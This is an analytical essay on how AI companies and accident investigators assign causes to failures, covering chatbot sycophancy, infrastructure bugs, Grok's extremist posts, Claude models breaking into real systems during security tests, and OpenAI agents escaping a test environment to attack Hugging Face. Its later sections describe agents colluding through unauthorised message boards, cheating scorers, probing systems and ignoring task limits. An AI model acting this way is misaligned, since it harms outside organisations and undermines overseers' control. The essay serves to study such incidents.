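When OpenAI restored the earlier version, it in effect tested what would have happened without the whole update. To find out which changes mattered, it would have had to train more models, because even three changes can be combined in eight ways and OpenAI had only the models with none of them and all of them. If removing any one change would have prevented the problem, each was a but-for cause. But if any two were enough to produce it, no single change was a but-for cause, as with the faulty monitor and the faulty switch. OpenAI reported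 no comparison of this kind and gave no figure for how much more often the updated model flattered people.

OpenAI was more definite about why it had released the update. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the other results were good. It later called this "the wrong call". This claim is much easier to accept, because holding the update back would have spared users its effects, whichever change caused them.

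### Three overlapping bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had started giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. The second occasionally made a model choose absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and could keep a model from considering the most probable token.

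Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the third bug. Its engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on the affected chips and correct results on ordinary processors. They confirmed that the bug had affected the model Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and for Opus 3 they had only user reports compatible with the bug. Five days before the postmortem, Anthropic had stated without qualification in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of the bugs affected Opus 3. In the postmortem, it says only that the compiler bug could have done so, which fits the evidence better.

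The compiler bug also shows how engineers can be wrong about a root cause. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. In August 2025, its engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Both the deeper bug and the removal were but-for causes of the bad output that followed.

Anthropic reported that the first bug initially misrouted 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. These figures don't show how many bad answers the bug caused, because Anthropic didn't report how often misrouted requests got a bad answer, or how often correctly routed ones did.

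In the worst hour, the bug misrouted 16% of requests. Suppose that 5% of correctly routed requests get a bad answer, that 8% of misrouted ones do, and that misrouting never improves an answer. Then 37.5% of the bad answers to misrouted requests would have been good without the bug, as would 9% of all bad answers in that hour. If half of the misrouted requests got a bad answer, with the same share of requests misrouted, the two figures would be 90% and 59%.

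The published figures support one causal estimate. Misrouting increased after Anthropic made a routine change on August 29 to how it spread requests across its servers. The original bug was necessary for all of the misrouting in the worst hour, and the August 29 change was necessary for at least 95% of it if the misrouting rate would otherwise have stayed at 0.8%.

Anthropic also wrote that the problems users reported were due to infrastructure bugs "alone". This is the least supported claim in the postmortem. Privacy rules limited which conversations the company's engineers could read, and the company admitted that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Some of those complaints were probably about occasional poor answers that the bugs didn't cause.

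### Grok's extremist posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update late on July 7 had accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched Grok off.

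xAI then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which instructions were responsible. (An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes.) It identified three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI also said that it had deleted the added instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had set off the extremist replies, to confirm that the problem was gone.

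xAI ran this proper counterfactual test within days, but it published no failure rates. It also didn't say whether it had removed the lines in groups or only one at a time. Removing them one at a time could miss lines that were each enough to cause the failure. Readers also can't tell whether deleting just one of the three lines would have prevented it.

The posts came within hours of the update, which supports xAI's account. But Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. If that instruction was still in force on July 8, it may have combined with the outdated ones to cause the posts.

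xAI and Musk also offered other explanations. CBS News quoted an early statement in which xAI spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". Musk blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer. xAI's full account then described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. But on July 12, at about the same time, Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, in a post reproduced by Maginative.

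Most of these explanations are compatible. An instruction to match the tone of a post can produce praise of Hitler only if the model can write such praise and tends to when prompted that way. The claim that users manipulated Grok has less support, because Grok wrote some of the posts without any manipulative prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified" on this point, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. His objection is much weaker against the claim about the outdated instructions, because they could also have affected replies to harmless posts.

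### Anthropic's models outside their tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice target and find hidden information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

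Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that six of 141,006 runs had led to break-ins. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in what the models were disposed to do. The models had written that the systems they found were part of the exercise, and the company accepted these statements as sincere. It also thought that a prompt clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models from using the internet, but it reported no test of this.

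In September, Anthropic revised its judgement. An AI agent had carried out the first search and missed a batch of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet.

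The reassessment relies heavily on replays from points within the original runs. In the most worrying run, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the run made it much less likely to do so.

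Anthropic then tested whether the mistaken belief had caused the conduct. It replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. On this evidence, the July explanation was at best incomplete, because the model often went ahead even when it had reason to doubt that its target was simulated.

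The replays also allow some of the calculations that Anthropic left out. When testers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, and 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. It never stopped without a reminder, so Tian and Pearl's upper and lower bounds coincide. Sampling error aside, the probability that the lack of a reminder was necessary for the model to carry on at that point was 0.90 for an immediate reminder and 0.40 for an earlier one. This weakens the July suggestion that a clearer prompt would probably have been enough, since the prompt comes at the start of a run that lasts many hours. The suggestion could still be right, because a clear limit might have stopped the model from starting down that path, and these replays began after it had.

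Replays also changed the meaning of the most reassuring fact in the July account. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was a real company. Anthropic found that in replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When testers replaced the company's name with an invented one, it never stopped. Recognising the company was therefore probably necessary for the model to stop, but it was far from sufficient. (The model might still have stopped later, if each further action gave it a fresh chance to reconsider.)

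In the same run, the practice target had shut down automatically, which left the model with an impossible task. When testers added instructions that let the model end such a task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that the target was gone. The lack of a permitted way to end the task therefore looks like a but-for cause of that break-in. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a similar problem in the fourth incident. The model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. Anthropic hasn't yet studied this incident as closely as the other three.

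In the third case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in four runs that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. When testers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

All of these rates may be inaccurate, because another Claude model often simulated the results of the agent's actions and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single rate, which is reasonable because a grading error would often affect both conditions alike.

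### The accounts compared

Anthropic's two accounts of the 2026 incidents have separate rows because their evidence is so different.

| Account | Failure | Cause named | Main evidence | What the company quantified | Counterfactual tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April and May 2025 | ChatGPT flattered users | Several training changes in combination | Experience with reward signals, and reviews that had no test for sycophancy | Nothing about sycophancy | Only the update as a whole |
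| Anthropic, September 2025 | Claude gave worse answers | Three infrastructure bugs | The timing of changes, and a reproduction of one bug | Requests and users exposed | For one bug, but not on every model |
| xAI, July 2025 | Grok posted extremist replies | A code update that added old instructions | Ablations of the instructions | Hours the update was live | Yes, but without published rates |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude models broke into outside systems | Configuration, and a false belief that the systems were simulated | Logs and the models' stated reasoning | Six runs out of 141,006 | No |
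| Anthropic, September 2026 | The same, plus a fourth incident | Configuration, biased reasoning and recklessness | Replays, follow-up questions and the models' internal signals | Rates of behaviour under each condition | Yes, for the first three incidents |

### Whether companies favour convenient causes

A company that investigates itself has a reason to prefer causes that are easy to fix or that lie outside its model. It can delete three lines of a prompt in a minute, and customers will probably worry less about one faulty update than about a model inclined to praise Hitler. Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, thought xAI's decisions about how to train its models likely caused Grok's antisemitic posts.

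xAI's record in 2025 gives critics some support. In February, its chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for a change that made Grok block results about Musk and Donald Trump, according to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). In May, when Grok gave off-topic replies about "white genocide", the company blamed "an unauthorized modification", as CBS News reported. The July explanation was the third in six months to blame a change that xAI said it had not intended. Each of them may be true. Even so, a company whose instructions keep changing by accident has a problem with how it approves changes, and that problem would be a cause of all three failures.

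The criticism also fits Anthropic's July 2026 account, because the company blamed the configuration more than the model and later had to revise the account. It fits OpenAI's account poorly, because OpenAI attributed the failure to its own training methods and a deliberate decision to launch, which are neither outside the model nor flattering to the company.

The companies' best defence is that the convenient causes are often the only ones they can test. An engineer can remove a line from a prompt and rerun the chatbot the same afternoon, but removing a suspected cause from training may mean training the model again. OpenAI's account supports this defence, because it relies the most on causes in training and has the least evidence for the particular causes it names. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared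 during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. Adding training exercises aimed at alignment reduced it, which is useful for repairing later models but doesn't show what caused it in Mythos 5.

A company can often test whether its model's dispositions contributed to a failure without finding out where they came from. xAI could have given the same outdated instructions to an earlier version of Grok, or to another company's model, and counted the extremist replies. If the other model had produced far fewer, Grok's own dispositions would also have been a cause. xAI's ablations showed that the instructions mattered, but it reported no such comparison, so its claim that the cause was independent of the language model remains unsupported.

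Anthropic made this kind of comparison in September 2026. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Taken at face value, these rates imply a probability of at least 0.62 that using Mythos 5 instead of a newer model was necessary for such an action. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet. But neither this comparison nor the replays that undermined the July account required retraining.

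Lack of suitable tests therefore can't explain why Anthropic put so much weight on configuration in July, but lack of time might. The company identified the three incidents on July 24 and published its account six days later, and it says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose them quickly. Self-interest would have led to the same account, so the account alone can't show whether time pressure or self-interest mattered more. Either way, the company could have reported the configuration error, which it had established, and left open how far the models were at fault.

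Journalists can simplify these accounts further. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September reassessment, states that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out". That fairly describes how the models got an internet connection, but not what they did with it, which takes up most of the reassessment.

The companies also decide how much of this to publish. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard yet for reporting misalignment and that the company was developing a framework. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that outsiders can check its reading of the model's reasoning, but they would also need the model to check the replays. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR's investigators will be able to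 read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with them.

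## Two accounts of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The attack that led Anthropic to search its own records has two published accounts, one from OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, and one from outside investigators. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant them to work separately and without internet access, but some got out of the test environment. Between July 11 and July 13, about 700 of the 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. On July 20, OpenAI connected the break-in to its tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

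Both accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's account covers the attack, its causes and the company's planned fixes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did and why. Neither account gives a probability that any cause was responsible, but OpenAI published enough figures to calculate an excess risk ratio for one cause.

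### OpenAI's three causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. The word "confluence" suggests that three separate things happened to coincide, and that the attack would not have happened if any of them had been missing.

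The company's own evidence suggests instead that the first two causes helped to produce the third. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks kept searching for another way to pass, and while searching, some of them started leaving messages, which brought in other agents. This link makes the combination less rare. Three independent events that each have a 10% chance will coincide about once in 1,000 tests, but if the first two nearly always lead to the third, all three will occur about once in 100. The first two causes also came together whenever the research model took the full test, because more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved and OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent. Agents in training had also been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May.

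OpenAI's list also leaves out its own decisions. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made some repairs, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after the tests resumed. Restarting the tests was therefore a but-for cause of the attack, at least as clearly as the impossible tasks were. OpenAI concedes elsewhere that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight bias may make outsiders too quick to blame the staff, but it doesn't affect what caused the attack.

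### What the unsolved tasks can explain

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this set. If the agents discussed D tasks in all, they discussed 0.93D of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D of the other 700. Dividing one rate by the other removes D:

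(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. The 93% is rounded, so the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51. The excess risk ratio among unsolved tasks is 1 − 1/47, or about 0.98. Over all the tasks discussed, it is 0.93 × 0.98, or about 0.91. If agents had discussed unsolved tasks at the same rate as solved ones, they would have discussed about 91% fewer tasks.

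A task that nobody has solved may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers think 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that nobody has solved. The estimate may be too high, or some models may have received credit for impossible tasks by getting the right answer in an unintended way, since OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got it. In the second case, the comparison group includes some impossible tasks, and the real contrast could be larger than 47 to 1.

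The 0.91 and the 0.98 describe tasks, not the agents that carried out the attack, so neither is the probability that impossible tasks caused it. Each task counts once, however many agents mentioned it, and an agent could discuss its task without taking part in the attack. OpenAI doesn't report how many agents with each kind of task joined the attack.

An impossible task was not enough to make an agent join the attack. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, with the tasks spread evenly among them, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all 700 attackers came from this group, 84% of the group would have taken no part in the attack, and at least 73% would never have used the message board.

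The calculation also doesn't account for the agents' influence on one another. An agent with a solvable task may have joined only because agents with impossible tasks had already set up the board. The calculation counts that agent as one that would have joined even without the impossible tasks, so removing those tasks might have reduced participation by more than 91%.

Even a reduction of that size might not have prevented the attack. Nine percent of 700 is 63 agents, and 63 might have been enough to break into Hugging Face, because a few agents made the important discoveries and the rest built on them. Most people who ask whether the impossible tasks caused the attack want to know how probable it is that the attack wouldn't have happened without those tasks, and the drop in participation doesn't measure that.

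Difficulty is also hard to separate from running time. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task can go on until its budget runs out, which for some agents took days. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance per hour of finding the message board, whatever its task. An agent that finishes in two hours has a 2% chance of finding it, and one that runs for three days on an impossible task has a 52% chance, even though the task did not make it more inclined to cheat. The impossible task would still be a cause, because it kept the agent running. But a time limit would then have worked about as well as removing the task, and OpenAI would need to know that before choosing a fix.

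None of the four areas in OpenAI's plan of action (security, monitoring, alignment and incident response) involves screening out impossible tasks, though the company did switch off ExploitGym. The omission is defensible because, according to OpenAI, the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. The company therefore needs agents that behave acceptably when a problem can't be solved that way.

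### Persistence, training and safeguards

OpenAI's main evidence for persistence is that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. This may be better evidence of causation than the comparison between tasks, because OpenAI set the amount of reasoning itself. If it gave each task to agents at every reasoning level, the difficulty of the tasks can't explain the difference, but the company doesn't say whether it did.

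The result is also more about the budget than the model. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be highly persistent, but showing that this training mattered would require comparing the model with a less persistent one given the same tasks and budget. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, we can't tell whether the research model was more inclined to attack or there were just more agents running it.

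OpenAI then used AI to review the recorded reasoning from past training runs for the origin of the behaviour. It found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for doing things it wasn't allowed to do. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, which its tools didn't allow, and earned its reward by taking control of more of the system than it should have.

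Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems also became more common during part of one run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, increased sharply.

One would expect these trends if rewards had taught the model to behave this way, or if the model was becoming more capable and so succeeded more often at things it had always been inclined to try. OpenAI reports no model trained without the faulty rewards, so it can't separate the two explanations. It does have a reason to suspect training, because the research model was in training during the weeks when other agents were already using an unauthorised message board. OpenAI thinks this kind of communication began as a generalisation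 from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together. That is plausible, but OpenAI describes no test of it.

OpenAI came closest to a counterfactual test when it measured the effect of its safeguards. It had deliberately run ExploitGym without the protections that customers' agents have, to measure the most the models could do. Afterwards, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 under the production setup, which includes instructions to stay within bounds. A factor of 100 implies an excess risk ratio of 0.99, meaning that the production setup would have prevented nearly all the compromises in the test.

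There are several reasons for caution. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" fall this far, which may mean it sometimes falls less. It describes the setup in one place as that of ChatGPT and in another as that of Codex, its coding agent. The company doesn't name the model it tested, and by July 25 it had stopped running the one behind most of the attack. The software and the instructions also changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven attackers out of 700, and they might have achieved nothing, or one of them might have found a way in.

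OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have stopped the attack only if staff had acted on it, and in June they correctly linked an alert to ExploitGym but let the run continue. As with the monitor and the cut-off switch in the database case, the monitoring and the response both have to work. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Together, the two changes make the claim that the attack would have been prevented much stronger. It would be stronger still if OpenAI had shown that the monitoring catches incidents it wasn't designed around. The company says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and a monitor improved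 in the same way should catch the incident that prompted the improvement.

### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed with the company to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how much they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour.

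Only the last of these asks directly about a cause, and Wijk and colleagues added it at OpenAI's request. They answer that this factor did contribute. Impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat, and the tasks' subject matter often led them to look online. They also point to the scale of the test, in which tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some with enough budget to continue for days. This let the agents take on large joint projects. OpenAI's list of three causes includes the long runs but not the number of agents.

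The two accounts therefore agree about impossible tasks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigators and OpenAI had worked independently. The investigators interviewed OpenAI's researchers and used data OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings for its own report.

The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check for gaps, they looked for the agent that had written each of 100 random messages, and found a likely author for 99. This is a strength of the final report, since the transcripts they had on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

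Nobody could read this much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

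One can't calculate from the transcripts how much the third of OpenAI's causes, the messages, raised the chance of an agent attacking. OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board, so the investigators' final set has no comparison group of agents that never saw it. The investigators found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. This is a better measure of how attractive the attack was than 700 out of 1,200, because the 1,200 presumably include agents whose runs had already ended.

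The timing is more informative. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until one of them showed that a method of getting data out of Hugging Face worked. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%. Such a sudden change is hard to explain unless most of them were responding to what they read. One agent mentioned both the messages and its task when it decided to continue an attack it knew was outside its instructions: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

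### Whether the agents wanted the answers

The two accounts differ about what the agents were trying to get. OpenAI writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, a conclusion Cotra had not expected.

Their case rests partly on the fact that, within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they didn't simply submit them. OpenAI's version of the test actually made no such check. An agent that already has the answer but expects to fail for cheating has little reason to steal it again and good reason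 to find out what the scorer checks.

The investigators also had their AI analysts read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag the motives each one expressed. An agent could have several tags.

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of past runs | 89 |
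| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two tags, so this count hardly favours either account. Each agent's main motive distinguishes the accounts better. The analysts judged it to be the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or past runs for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want a record of a past run because it contained a solution or because it showed how the scorer had treated one.

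The motive may also have changed during the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the search for a way into Hugging Face began when one agent wanted a restricted collection of another model's attempts at a similar test. That fits OpenAI's description fairly well. The 100 tagged agents joined two days later, when the effort to fool the scorer was well under way.

The evidence published so far makes the investigators' account more convincing for most of the agents. OpenAI gives no count of motives for the attack, and its description may be influenced by what it found in training, where most cheating consisted of looking up answers. But the evidence supports only the claim that most of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, and a more careful reading of the transcripts could change the 60% figure considerably.

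If the investigators are right, the agents' false belief about the scorer is another candidate for a but-for cause, and one that OpenAI's list of three leaves out. An agent that knew the truth could have submitted its answer on July 9 and finished, two days before the break-in. It would still have cheated, but it would have had no need of Hugging Face. The belief also makes a difference to repairs. Keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop agents that already have them. (Telling agents that nobody checks for cheating would remove the motive too, but no company is likely to want that repair.)

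An investigator could test this by replaying copies of an agent from just before it joined the attack. The investigator could tell some copies how the scorer really worked, tell the others nothing about it, and count how many joined in each group. Without such a test, the evidence for the motive is mostly what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

### What OpenAI left out of scope

The investigators couldn't run that replay on the research model, which mattered most, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the attackers, and they report no replays with it.

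In July, before the investigation began, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this one. The table compares the topics Wijk and colleagues list from that proposal with what each account covered.

| Topic | In METR's July proposal | Outside investigation | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
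| Whether the test contributed | No, added at OpenAI's request | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern | Yes | Out of scope | In part, from reviews of training |
| Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Yes | Out of scope | Not answered |
| How the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it | Yes | Out of scope | Yes, without an outside check |

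The excluded topics would have been the most useful for general causal claims and forecasts. A detailed history of one week can show how this attack developed, but finding out whether the same model would attack again, or do something worse, requires looking at other weeks or running the model under other conditions.

The dates had a similar effect. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The one earlier transcript the investigators saw, from June 26, shows an agent discovering that others were already using a message board. So whatever first led agents to communicate this way happened before the period began. OpenAI's own report dates the first such message to May.

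### The dispute over access

Critics of the arrangement objected to the narrow range of dates and questions, the lack of access to the research model, and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to judge conduct it had taken part in. Some also denied that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and could refuse to invite the same people back if it disliked what they wrote. One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that the planning had started before the period they were allowed to study. Defenders said the arrangement was much better than having only the company's word, and pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when its first sets of data proved inadequate.

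Wijk and colleagues had answered some of this in advance. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They state at the front of the report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. It was also agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and the critics learned from that description the terms they objected to.

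In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and negotiations over what to remove. They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims. This candour is useful, but even with a statement about redactions, readers can see only where a passage is missing, not where the investigators chose a milder word or a different emphasis.

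Some evidence suggests that OpenAI didn't dictate the findings. The report contradicts the company's account of the agents' motives, and it reveals that agents could have passed by submitting answers obtained in an unintended way. The terms had a larger effect on which causes the investigators could find. They had permission to look for causes in the test, the messages and the agents' stated reasons, but they couldn't trace the behaviour to a reward in training or assess the decision to restart the tests on July 7. OpenAI published unflattering evidence about its training, so it wasn't hiding the subject, but nobody outside the company has checked that evidence.

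One critic suggested that the law should require AI companies to accept outside investigation of sufficiently serious incidents. Investigators would then not need an invitation, so their worry about discouraging future ones would matter much less.

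## How regulators and accident investigators state causes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, can inspect wreckage, demand records and question witnesses without a company's consent. It describes its main tasks as determining the probable cause of accidents and recommending ways to prevent future ones.

### What "probable cause" commits the Board to

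Federal law requires the Board to establish the "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. Its members vote on a short statement that names the probable cause and usually some contributing factors. "Probable" describes how strong the evidence is. When the members call a factor a probable cause, they claim that it helped to produce the accident and that the evidence favours this explanation over its rivals. They don't claim that it was the only cause or that it contributed more than the others.

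The Board does not attach percentages to causes, and they would be hard to calculate. Investigators can rarely repeat a crash hundreds of times with and without a suspected factor, so they usually have no failure rates to compare. Many readers would also mistake a percentage for a share of the blame.

Congress has barred litigants from using any part of a Board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Lawyers can still use the factual reports by the Board's staff, which contain measurements and interviews, but they have to prove causation with their own experts. The rule makes sense because manufacturers and operators help the Board investigate, and would have more reason to hold back if courts could use its findings to decide who pays. It also lets the Board name a cause on evidence that a court might consider too weak and leave the uncertainty unresolved, whereas the judges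 in Hotson's case had to give a yes-or-no answer on causation.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the employee's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

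The Board listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and too little protection against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests.

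The same facts would have supported choosing a different cause. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The table lists some of the candidate causes.

| Factor | Alternative for comparison | Would the alternative have saved her? | The Board's label |
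|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking at her phone | An attentive operator | Probably; the Board thought she would have had time to react | Probable cause |
| Managers rarely reviewed video of operators at work | Regular reviews | Perhaps, if they had ended the use of phones | Contributing factor, as part of Uber's oversight |
| The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Software that did | Probably, given several seconds' warning | Not named separately |
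| Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking | Braking left on | Probably; it avoided the collision in most of the manufacturer's simulations | Not named separately |

On this evidence, the phone, the software and the disabled braking were all probable but-for causes. The Board chose the phone, the cause that involved a person breaking a rule shortly before the death, as the work on norms and causal selection would predict. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that hadn't made safety its top priority. The Board could easily have named those decisions as the probable cause and the phone as a contributing factor.

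On the website Visual Expert, a commentator calls the Board's conclusions "highly surprising" because the Board accepted research showing that people who monitor highly automated vehicles soon become less vigilant. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, because if Uber gave its operators a job that people predictably do badly, the operator's lapse was partly a result of that decision. But looking at a phone is more than the slow loss of attention that the research describes, and the operator's distraction was still a cause even if it was predictable.

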